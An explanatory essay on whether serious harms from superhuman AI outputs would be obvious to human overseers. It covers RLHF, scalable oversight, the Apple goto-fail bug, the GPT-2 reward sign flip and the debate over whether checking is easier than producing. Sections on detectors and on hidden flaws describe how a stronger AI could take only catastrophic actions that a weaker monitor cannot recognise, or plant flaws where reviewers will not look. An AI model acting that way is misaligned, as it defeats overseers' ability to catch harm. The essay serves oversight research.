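# Would serious harms from superhuman AI outputs look like blatant failures?

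## What does it mean for a failure to be blatant?

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. During training, people's ratings shape how a system behaves. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether to use each output. The overseer is the person or team who makes that decision, with whatever tools they have. A superhuman output is a plan, program, research result or piece of advice that the overseer could not have produced. AI systems already produce some of these.

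Some people think overseers need only reject outputs that are plainly terrible, because anything dangerous enough to matter would look terrible. Others expect the most dangerous errors to look like good work. Much of the disagreement depends on what "look terrible" means and who is judging the output.

### Training on human judgements

The usual way to train a model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It builds on the observation that people can often recognise a good answer but can rarely write down a formula for one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the steps. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Their choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the raters would. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher. This can take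 surprisingly few human judgements. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plans for making AI systems safe, gives a figure of about 50,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

Training pushes a model towards outputs that the reward model predicts raters will approve of. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes two ways this goes wrong. First, with too much training, the model can find outputs that score highly but make no sense, because the reward model gives a score to any string of text. People can usually recognise these outputs as nonsense, and developers limit the problem by penalising the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The second problem arises when the model is smarter than its raters. The textbook warns that novel work may be wasted because raters mark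 it down when they cannot follow it. For safety, the more important risk is that raters score flawed work too highly because they cannot see what is wrong with it.

Raters often disagree even on ordinary material. The OpenAI essay reports that two raters agreed about 70 to 80 percent of the time on requests from the company's customers, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* notes that most of the major RLHF papers give no agreement figures. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) argues that any method that relies on direct human assessment becomes impractical once outputs exceed what people can take in.

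### Help for the judge

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term with two slightly different standard definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents both. One, from 2016, concerns making good use of limited human attention, while the other, from 2022, concerns supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

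Human attention for reviewing AI output is already short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human review long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The main proposed remedy is AI-assisted evaluation, in which an AI system criticises or tests an output and a person uses the results to judge it. In the simplest version, one model proposes a plan, a second names the plan's greatest weakness, and the human decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters. This can take far less work than assessing the plan without help. Recursive reward modelling also trains the critics on human judgements, with further AI help in judging the critics. In debate, two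 systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In process supervision, people or models rate each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Wen and colleagues propose having the human judge a critique of a critique, on the theory that each further level is easier to assess than the one below.

It is unclear how well any of this will hold up. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the methods for AI agents in real use, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. BlueDot Impact's introductory explainer, *what is recursive reward modelling*, likewise says that method's outputs may eventually become too complex for people to evaluate even with AI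 help.

### What the overseer has to be able to do

A blatant failure is a severe error that a competent overseer would recognise from the output in the time available before acting on it. If the same overseer would accept the output, the failure is subtle.

If every severe error is blatant, overseers only need to tell terrible outputs from the rest to keep people safe. They will miss some mediocre work, which will lose users some value but won't cause a catastrophe. But if some severe errors are subtle, overseers have to fully judge an output's quality, which for a superhuman output means finding a hidden fault in something they could not have made.

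A cautious overseer can reject whatever they do not understand. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives an example in which an AI writes a program that relies on a certain large number being prime, with no evidence beyond something like intuition. An AI assistant points out the gap, and the overseer rejects the program, whether or not the number is prime. This policy can waste work, possibly a lot of it. More caution also won't help when a subtle failure leaves overseers believing they understand the output, because the policy works only when they notice that they don't.

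### Severity and visibility

Severity is how much harm follows if someone acts on the output, whether or not anyone notices the error. Visibility is how easily the overseer would recognise the error before anyone acts on the output. The definitions don't link severity to visibility, so any link must come from how harm happens. The examples below are invented.

| | Code | Plan | Science | Advice |
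|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild, visible** | Misspells the label on a button | Books a meeting on a public holiday | Leaves the units off a chart | Addresses the client by the wrong name |
| **Mild, hidden** | Runs two percent slower than it could | Sends a van two miles out of its way | Rounds a figure the wrong way in the fourth decimal place | Recommends the second-cheapest insurer as the cheapest |
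| **Severe, visible** | Wipes the customer database in its opening line | Sends evacuees towards the fire | Recommends a drug that killed more patients than the placebo did | Tells a patient to take a hundred times the dose on the label |
| **Severe, hidden** | Makes encryption keys that an attacker can guess | Puts the backup generators on the same flood plain as the main supply | Clears a drug whose harm begins years after the trial ends | Pairs two medicines that are safe apart and damage the heart together |

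Failures can be far more severe than any in the table. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the theoretical AI safety group Alignment Research Center, uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, even once. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not. Nearly all the errors that anyone has counted are far less severe than catastrophes in this sense, so they provide evidence about catastrophes only by analogy.

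Each output in the bottom row looks fine to someone who doesn't know a particular outside fact, such as where the river floods or what the second medicine does to the first. A pharmacist with a database of drug interactions would see the problem in the last example in seconds, which would move that example up a row.

### Who looks, for how long, with what tools

Whether a failure is blatant depends partly on the reader, as an example from mathematics shows. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, includes a short, incorrect version of the theorem. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The incorrect version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so it is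 false because the equation holds when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error on reading it, according to the post. A reader who doesn't know that Lean counts zero as a natural number would think the theorem was stated correctly.

An expert can also miss an error because the material is long. The same post describes a Lean statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, any of which could contain a mistake like the one about zero.

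Whether a failure is blatant also depends on how much time the overseer has. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that overseers will more often face actions a human could understand after an impractical amount of work than actions no human could ever understand, which are what people tend to imagine. Suppose an AI has fixed a bug and submitted the change, and a reviewer must decide how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole. Given days, the reviewer can study the surrounding code and the full record of what the AI did, but in ten minutes they can only skim. Because overseers have many actions to check, they must limit the effort they put into each, and that limit determines how subtle an error they can detect. According to the essay, it is implausible that a dangerous action by an AI only somewhat smarter than people would stay hidden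 if the whole project's resources went into examining it, but very plausible that it would stay hidden under a realistic amount of scrutiny.

Tools can make obvious an error that no reader would notice. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at a line a second without sleep. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day based on four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and several separately written proof checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers would have flagged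 a false step anywhere in the 17 million lines, even though a reader would not have seen it. These checks did not require anyone to understand the argument. Four days after the release, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was still too long and rough to tell whether it held ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

However, a tool checks only what someone gives it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would have mistaken a check of some lesser result for a check of the main theorem.

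Whether an error is blatant depends on the overseer, the time they have to check and the tools they can use. The claim that dangerous errors will be blatant means little until someone specifies all three.

### When the error shows

Some errors are visible on reading, like the misplaced zero in Fermat's theorem. Others stay hidden until somebody runs a test, as a bad line in the Riemann proof would have. Both kinds can count as blatant, since the overseer can find them before acting on the output.

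The line between testing an output and acting on it is not always clear, though. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* points out that if overseers fear a program contains an attack on the machine they would test it on, they have to review it without running it. Rewriting it from scratch may then be easier than finding the flaw. A test that would expose the error helps only if they have a safe place to run it.

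A third group of errors becomes visible through early consequences, when someone accepts the output, sees something go slightly wrong, and stops. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers fit this pattern or came close, and all three were retracted over a sign error within about six weeks of the release. Errors found only after acceptance are by definition not blatant, but they may still be survivable. That depends on whether the harm builds slowly, whether anyone is watching, and whether the action can be undone, which is possible for a published theorem but not for a virus that has begun to spread.

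The last kind of error is visible only in hindsight. The OpenAI essay discusses a hypothetical AI that predicts very well how chemicals act on the body but cannot explain its predictions. The AI designs a drug, and human experts with AI assistance cannot tell from the design whether it is safe. They run trials, but the trials end before a slow side effect appears, so nobody can see the error until patients have been harmed. The signs may then look obvious, partly because people who know an outcome overestimate how clear it was beforehand. When someone argues that a past disaster had plain warning signs, a useful question is whether the people who approved the design could have seen them, or whether the signs appeared only once the design was in use.

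### Three claims

The strong claim is that all severe errors are blatant. A single severe error that a competent overseer examined properly and accepted would refute the general claim, though a defender could still say it holds for the very worst harms. The weak claim is that most severe errors are blatant. That would make overseers useful, but it offers little reassurance where one accepted error could cause a catastrophe. The opposing claim is that most of the severe errors that reach use are subtle.

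The weak claim and the opposing claim can both be true, because review removes noticeable errors and leaves the others. The opposing claim would be false if most disasters came from errors that somebody had recognised and let through, or that any competent person who looked would have recognised.

The Alignment Research Center considers a related but weaker claim. It assumes that a catastrophe detector, a check that developers could use in training an AI, has a reasonable chance of catching a catastrophic action of any kind, though it may miss some. Suppose the chance is one in ten and the checks are independent. An AI that proposes seven catastrophic actions during training would then have a better than even chance of being caught at least once, so even a weak detector would help to tell a dangerous system from a safe one.

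The group says it does not know how to build such a detector. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine the stronger one's proposals. The weaker AI would have extra time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag any part it did not understand. This might still fail if the stronger AI is much smarter. If there are catastrophic actions that the weaker AI has no chance of recognising, and the stronger one knows which they are, it could take only those and look harmless throughout. Repeated checking would not help in that case, because it makes detection more likely only when each check has some chance of succeeding.

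## Does a large harm need a large, visible error?

If all severe errors are blatant, there must be a link between how much harm an output does and how easily an overseer can foresee that harm. One argument for such a link is that great harm requires large effects on the world, large effects require unusual actions or resources, and unusual actions stand out. On this argument, an AI about to cause great harm would have to propose something strange, such as ordering a tonne of a restricted poison, which an overseer could refuse without understanding the rest of the plan.

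According to *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on having people block an AI's dangerous actions while it learns, human operators watching in real time could have prevented the bad outcomes in two cases. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. In the other, Facebook's news-sharing algorithms gave false stories a platform during the 2016 US election. The claim is easy to believe of Tay, since anyone reading the tweets could tell they were offensive. But an operator watching Facebook's algorithms would have seen people sharing news stories as usual, and would have had to know which stories were false.

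The slides for the same work, Evans's *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, define a catastrophe as an action the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Driving too slowly is a poor action, while leaving the road and hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. This definition makes every catastrophe visible, because an action the overseer would accept doesn't count as one. If severity instead means the amount of harm, noticed or not, the claim that severe harms come from visible errors still needs an argument.

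### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it is about effects, and an overseer has to judge an output before the output has any. A large effect can also be the sum of thousands of small ones, none of which looks alarming.

The second premise works best where people have to supply all the force themselves. A thousand people with shovels would need years to flood a valley, and everyone would notice. But the operator of an existing dam can flood it by opening the gates, a routine action. Similarly, a phone maker regularly sends software updates to all its customers, and a disastrous update needs no more resources than a good one. The premise therefore already fails for dams and phones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler goes further and predicts that a really intelligent system with almost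 any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions.

The third premise depends on what the overseer is used to. Superhuman work will often look strange, so strangeness won't distinguish dangerous outputs from merely new ones. Dangerous actions can also look ordinary. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a training method in which a judge reads records of what an AI did and marks any that are catastrophic. The developer searches for situations that produce such records and trains the AI on them until the search finds no more. Christiano thinks a human judge may be enough for weak systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that "look inoffensive to a human judge". He proposes using a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training as the judge, but leaves open how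 to build such a team.

### Continuous and discrete systems

The argument also draws on the feeling that a big effect must have a big cause. We get this feeling partly from everyday objects. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave examples in a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*: a pencil pressed slightly harder draws a slightly thicker line, and a violinist whose finger lands a little off plays a little out of tune.

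A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose *x* is a sound design and *y* is a flawed version of it, *d* measures how different the two are, and *H* is the extra harm that *y* does. If there is a constant *L* such that

*H* ≤ *L* × *d*,

then *d* must be at least *H*/*L*. With *L* equal to 10, a harm of 1,000 units needs a change of at least 100 units. If *L* is modest and large changes are easy to see, severity does bring visibility.

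David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned defence against nuclear missiles, explained why this reasoning fails for software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) divides engineered systems into analog and discrete ones. Within an analog system's normal operating range, a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output, and there are "no hidden surprises". Discrete systems jump between separate states. When the states are few, engineers can test them all. Computer hardware has a great many states, but much of it consists of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively one at a time. Software has far more states and little repetition, so engineers can't test it in either way. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would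 not remove.

Dijkstra likewise argued that changing a single bit of a program can have "the most drastic consequences", and that no useful measure of distance between programs matches small changes with small effects. In the inequality, *L* is so large for a program that *H*/*L* is less than one character, so the bound rules out nothing.

Programs are also harder to test. If a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a range, we can trust it with the sizes in between. Wordyard (2007), a blog that discusses Parnas's essays, makes the same comparison with the volume knob on a radio. But a program that passes tests on two inputs can still fail on the inputs between them.

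The contrast between analog systems and software has limits. A loaded column hardly changes until it buckles, and Parnas's claim about analog systems covered only their normal operating range. In software, plenty of one-character changes do nothing, and many others cause a blatant failure by stopping the program from compiling. A tiny error can do enormous harm because software is discrete, but that doesn't mean the error will be hard to find.

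John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected to Parnas's pessimism. In a July 1985 note, *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had already argued that logical methods were far from handling even small software systems. Computers can now check far longer proofs than they could then, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although that proof is about numbers and not a working program. A proof checker also needs a statement of what to prove, and it can't supply knowledge that the programmers lack. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" in missile defence software partly because its programmers would not know the characteristics of the enemy's weapons, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war.

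### One duplicated line

On February 21, 2014, Apple released a security update for the iPhone. It fixed an error in the code that sets up encrypted connections, such as the one between a phone and a bank. During the setup the server sends a temporary key with a signature, which shows that the key comes from the real site. The phone is supposed to check the signature. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post by the security engineer Adam Langley, printed the faulty lines from Apple's published source code. They are shortened here, with explanatory comments added between the /* and */ marks:

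```c
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;   /* runs only if the step above went wrong */
    goto fail;   /* the duplicate, which always runs */
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)  /* never reached */
    goto fail;
...                 /* the signature check is in here */
fail:
    return err;  /* still 0, which means "no error" */
```

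In the C programming language, an "if" without braces controls only the next statement, so the first "goto fail" runs only when there is an error, but the second runs even when there is none. It jumps past the signature check to the end of the function. By then the previous step has succeeded and set *err* to zero, so the function reports success. An attacker between the phone and the bank could sign with the wrong key, or not sign at all, and the phone would accept the connection.

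Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* states that such an attacker "may capture or modify data" in protected sessions. TechRadar quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green calling the flaw "as bad as you could imagine". *The Apple goto fail vulnerability* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that the flaw was present in iOS 6, released in September 2012, but not in the final version of iOS 5, from May that year. iPhones were therefore exposed for about seventeen months.

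The lines look harmless because the indentation makes the second "goto fail" appear to depend on the "if", like the first. The same two words also follow every check in the function, so one more copy blends in. And the word "fail" suggests that the program is rejecting something, but the jump makes it accept everything.

Running the program didn't reveal the bug either. Honest servers send good signatures, which the phone would have accepted even without the bug. Only a test with a bad signature would have exposed it. Langley tried a stripped-down version of the code on two widely used compilers with the "all warnings" option on, and neither gave a warning. One had a separate option that would have produced one. Wheeler found that the other still accepted an option for detecting unreachable code but now ignored it.

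Experts disagreed about how hidden the error was. Langley called it a "subtle bug deep in the code", though he was confident that his colleagues would have caught it in review. The security researcher Steven Bellovin wrote in *Goto Fail* (2014) that the doubled line would "stick out like a sore thumb" to any programmer who looked, because two such statements in a row never make sense. He thought a 2003 attempt to sabotage the Linux operating system was much harder to spot, because it used "=", which sets a value in C, where any programmer would expect "==", which compares two values. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014) that he had no idea whether someone had planted Apple's extra line on purpose, but that this was exactly how he would have done it.

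If Bellovin is right, reviewers could have seen the "goto fail" error, but its severity did not make it easier to notice. Bellovin compares the extra line to a 1971 paperback of the novel *Lord of Light*, in which the printer had repeated a paragraph. That mistake was of the same kind and at least as easy to notice, but it did no harm. A reader could not tell from the duplicated text alone which mistake mattered, and would need to know what the surrounding code was for.

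People who know where a failure would do the most harm can check those places more carefully. Wheeler describes a standard for aircraft software that grades programs by how bad a failure would be. From the "major" grade upwards, tests must run every statement at least once. A rule like that at Apple would have drawn attention to the lines that never ran. Extra checking can therefore make severe errors easier to spot, if someone has worked out beforehand where the danger lies and does the checking. Apple's programmers almost certainly knew that signature checking was critical, but they still missed the error.

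### One flipped sign

A tiny error can also produce obvious results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings (RLHF), with the usual penalty for straying too far from natural language. One task was to continue a passage in a positive tone.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought low ratings while still writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent.

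The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after the training had finished. They suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, so that any of the people rating the text could halt the training. The raters needed no expertise to recognise the failure, but they had no way to act on it.

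The same project had a milder problem that was harder to see. For summaries, the researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the model learned to copy. On news articles, 98 percent of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says the researchers disagreed with the raters and suspected them of saving time by choosing whichever summary copied. In this project, the worst failure was the easiest to see, as the argument from severity predicts.

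### Visible causes and visible outputs

The two bugs were similar in size, but people could detect them in different places. A cause is visible when an overseer can find the fault by inspecting the thing that contains it, and an output is visible when an overseer can tell from it that something is wrong, even without knowing why. A programmer reading Apple's function could find the extra line, but a person using the phone saw nothing odd. The GPT-2 researchers missed the reversed sign in their code, but anyone who read a single paragraph of the model's text would have noticed something was wrong.

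When an AI writes a program, an overseer can look for the cause of a harm or for the harm itself. Finding the cause means reading the code, which takes more work the longer the code is. Watching what the program does can take much less work, and if it behaves terribly, the overseer can reject it without finding the fault. But a test run shows only what the program does under the test's conditions. If the GPT-2 bug had affected one passage in a million, the researchers could have read samples all day without finding anything wrong.

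A more severe harm is easier to notice when it appears immediately in the output and the reader knows the domain. Offensive text meets these conditions. Making it worse adds more of what readers object to, so the worst examples are the easiest to reject. By contrast, the damage from the "goto fail" bug depended on how many phones ran the code and what data their owners sent through it, and neither affected how the duplicated line of code looked.

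The connection weakens when any of the conditions fails. Harm that occurs only under attack, on a rare input or after many years won't appear in an ordinary trial, however great it is. When harm depends on outside facts, the output can look fine, as the false stories on Facebook did. For superhuman work, the hardest condition to meet is having someone who knows the domain. Almost anyone could judge GPT-2's text, and any competent C programmer could have understood Apple's function, but nobody may yet know what a terrible version of a new kind of drug or a research result beyond current theory would look like.

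## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People can often judge work they could not have done themselves. A chess player who loses to a computer can see that they have lost without understanding its moves. If superhuman outputs are like this, overseers may not need to be as capable as an AI system to catch its serious errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, that no AI output could save the world and also be safe to use just because humans had checked it. His argument has three steps. First, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than people will consider options they never thought of. Second, its outputs act through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people can't inspect an output and tell whether its consequences will be good. The third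 step concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His stand-in example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. People can't do that now, so a plan that would work must rely on something they don't know, which means they can't trace all its effects.

He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know. They could check that it worked by switching it on and feeling the cold, but it would be harder for them to find out what else it did.

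Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that "verification is much, much easier than generation" in almost every field of research and development. He gave no examples, and said he had mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, saying that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as convincing demonstrations of the risk or progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Overseers would then check many modest pieces of work rather than a single plan to change the world.

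### Confirming a flaw

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) made a more detailed case that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding a subtle bug in a large body of code is hard, but if a second AI system identifies the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can check the bug directly. Leike thinks the same holds in many other areas. For example, people can tell who is winning a match without being good enough to play in it, and can choose between phones without knowing how to build one.

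The method works because one example can prove that a program is flawed, but no single example can prove that it works on every input. Overseers with good critics can therefore confirm that an output is bad, but their only evidence that an output is good is that the critics found nothing wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the critics are. Leike granted that a reviewer with this kind of help might still miss some problems.

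In an online exchange, Christiano said the most useful counterexample would be software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that people would miss most such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at juries, which he considers wildly unreliable. If jurors get cases wrong after hearing both lawyers, they must sometimes fail to recognise a flaw that a lawyer has pointed out. Another participant doubted that this was the main reason juries go wrong.

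Leike's case is strong for code, because overseers can usually check a critic's claim about a bug by running the program on the input said to trigger it. They have no similar way to check a critic's claim that an economic plan will cause a crisis in ten years.

### Problems with no written test

Leike also drew on an idea from computer science. Suppose someone asks whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 100. Finding one by hand takes a while, but anyone told "89" can divide and get 97. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the division almost instantly, while the search may take longer than anyone could wait. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that some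 problems in NP can't be solved that quickly.

NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so examples from NP don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. In a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth restates the lesson as "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He then gives an example in which checking is harder: a program that eventually stops is easy to write, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

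Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't need such a method. If the overseer asks for a program that stops and receives one whose behaviour they can't work out, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This cautious policy of rejecting whatever you don't understand answers the example, as long as simple versions of the useful outputs exist and the overseer is right about which outputs they understand.

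For many decisions, nobody can write down a test for the best answer. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers choosing the refrigerator that best fits his own long-term values. To treat this as a problem in NP, he would need a procedure that takes the facts about a refrigerator and returns "yes" only if it is the best one. He has no idea how to write that procedure, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

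In some of his other examples, the work stays hard to judge even after the outcome is known. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made one connector still doesn't know whether it was sound.

### Easier and easy enough

Wentworth thinks such cases are normal. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he thinks he would usually find an avoidable fault that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to have fixed. He describes getting a sore neck at a desk and only later working out that the screen had been at a bad angle. When buyers don't notice a flaw, the maker has no reason to fix it. For the same reason, he expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to have unnoticed flaws.

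Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the original claim was only that checking an answer is *easier* than producing it. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would refute that only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, pointed out that he can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one.

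Shah is right about what Christiano's claim says, but overseers need something stronger. The claim is that checking an output well enough to rule out a severe error is easier than producing it. Safe oversight requires that the overseer be able to do the checking. This doesn't follow from the claim when the output is superhuman, because producing it is beyond the overseer's ability. Suppose producing the output has a difficulty of 100 and the overseer can manage tasks up to 10. Checking could be much easier than producing and have a difficulty of 5, which the overseer can manage, or 50, which they can't. A single scale of difficulty is a simplification, but the argument has the same gap without it.

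Leike accepted a version of this point in a separate discussion. He wrote that if humans without help could be relied on never to accept a bad alignment proposal, ordinary training on human ratings should be enough for a first useful system. He thought humans probably couldn't be relied on for this, so he wanted AI to help them check proposals.

Xu also accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most important properties are. Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough if people's survival depends on it, and gave two examples: whether an AI is strategically deceiving its overseers, and whether it builds another AI.

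That answer is logically sound, but the household examples don't show how common such properties are. A badly placed screen is a mild failure. Lawsuits and safety rules give makers an extra reason to remove dangerous faults, so severe hidden faults could be much rarer in homes than mild ones.

### Learning how to check

Leike gave another reason to expect alignment research to be easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, people with good ideas would struggle to convince others, who would find the ideas as hard to judge as to invent. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, thought the opposite problem was more likely. He wrote that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, and pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography.

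Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing it. He thought many of the historical failures Dai had in mind involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have tried to close if they'd had cheap AI labour.

Dai then asked how much work it had taken to learn to recognise a good cipher. Before anyone could design the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used across the internet, cryptographers had spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a cipher has to resist. One was differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Dai guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. People still can't prove that AES is secure, so they don't fully know how to recognise a good cipher.

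Christiano compared the work of judging one more cipher with the work of designing it, while Dai also counted the work of learning how to judge ciphers. Earlier experts have already done that learning for familiar kinds of output, but nobody has done it for a superhuman output in a new field, and the overseer may face a decision long before anyone does. Dai added that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better comparison.

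### When the author hides the flaw

Most everyday checking assumes that the author is trying to do good work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a manager whose review process would catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee had deliberately hidden. The review can still be good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation because it considers how the work was produced as well as the work itself. Similarly, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may rely on its authors' reputations. Overseers usually have less of this kind of evidence about an AI system than about a colleague.

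A deliberately hidden flaw can be much harder to catch than an honest mistake. In an invented example, a reviewer has time to read a tenth of a program carefully and chooses the most error-prone tenth, which contains half of the honest mistakes. If the reviewer spots every error in those lines, they will catch half of the honest mistakes. But an author who knows the reviewer's habits can put a deliberate flaw in the other nine-tenths, where the reviewer will miss it. Reading more helps, but the author can still hide a flaw in any part that the reviewer doesn't read.

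Christiano agreed that this advantage explains nearly all the cases where checking is hard. He again proposed using AI systems to search for the flaw, since overseers can confirm it once an AI has found it. Wentworth worried about flaws designed to fool both the human and the checking tools, which would defeat a policy of sending back only doubtful work. Yudkowsky similarly argued that people couldn't guarantee that a plan was safe even if it came from a human who was as smart as they are and trying to fool them.

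Overseers can regain the advantage by changing how they set the task. For example, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to check that it's harmless. They accept a simpler format in which visitors can do less damage. Overseers can also make the author supply evidence. If someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the result, finding the primes is very hard, but if they must hand over the primes too, anyone can check the multiplication.

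### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof takes this approach furthest, because the author has to supply every step for a computer to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a Lean proof that filled 175,187 files and written versions that ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even so, people had to read very little to check the proof.

They did have to read the statement. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written *ζ*(*s*), which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The claim is that

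if *ζ*(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Someone had to confirm that the Lean version correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, and that "zeta function" has its usual mathematical meaning in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities took the vetted statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which also contains the definition of the zeta function. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the five theorems proved in the Lean files and explains why they express the hypothesis and its generalisation. He also had the files scanned for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

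Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the argument, with help from several AI systems. The November 22 version is 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove outright. People can therefore check some superhuman work reliably before they understand it. This counts against any general claim that overseers can't judge what they don't understand. But it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about consequences, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on what happens when people use it.

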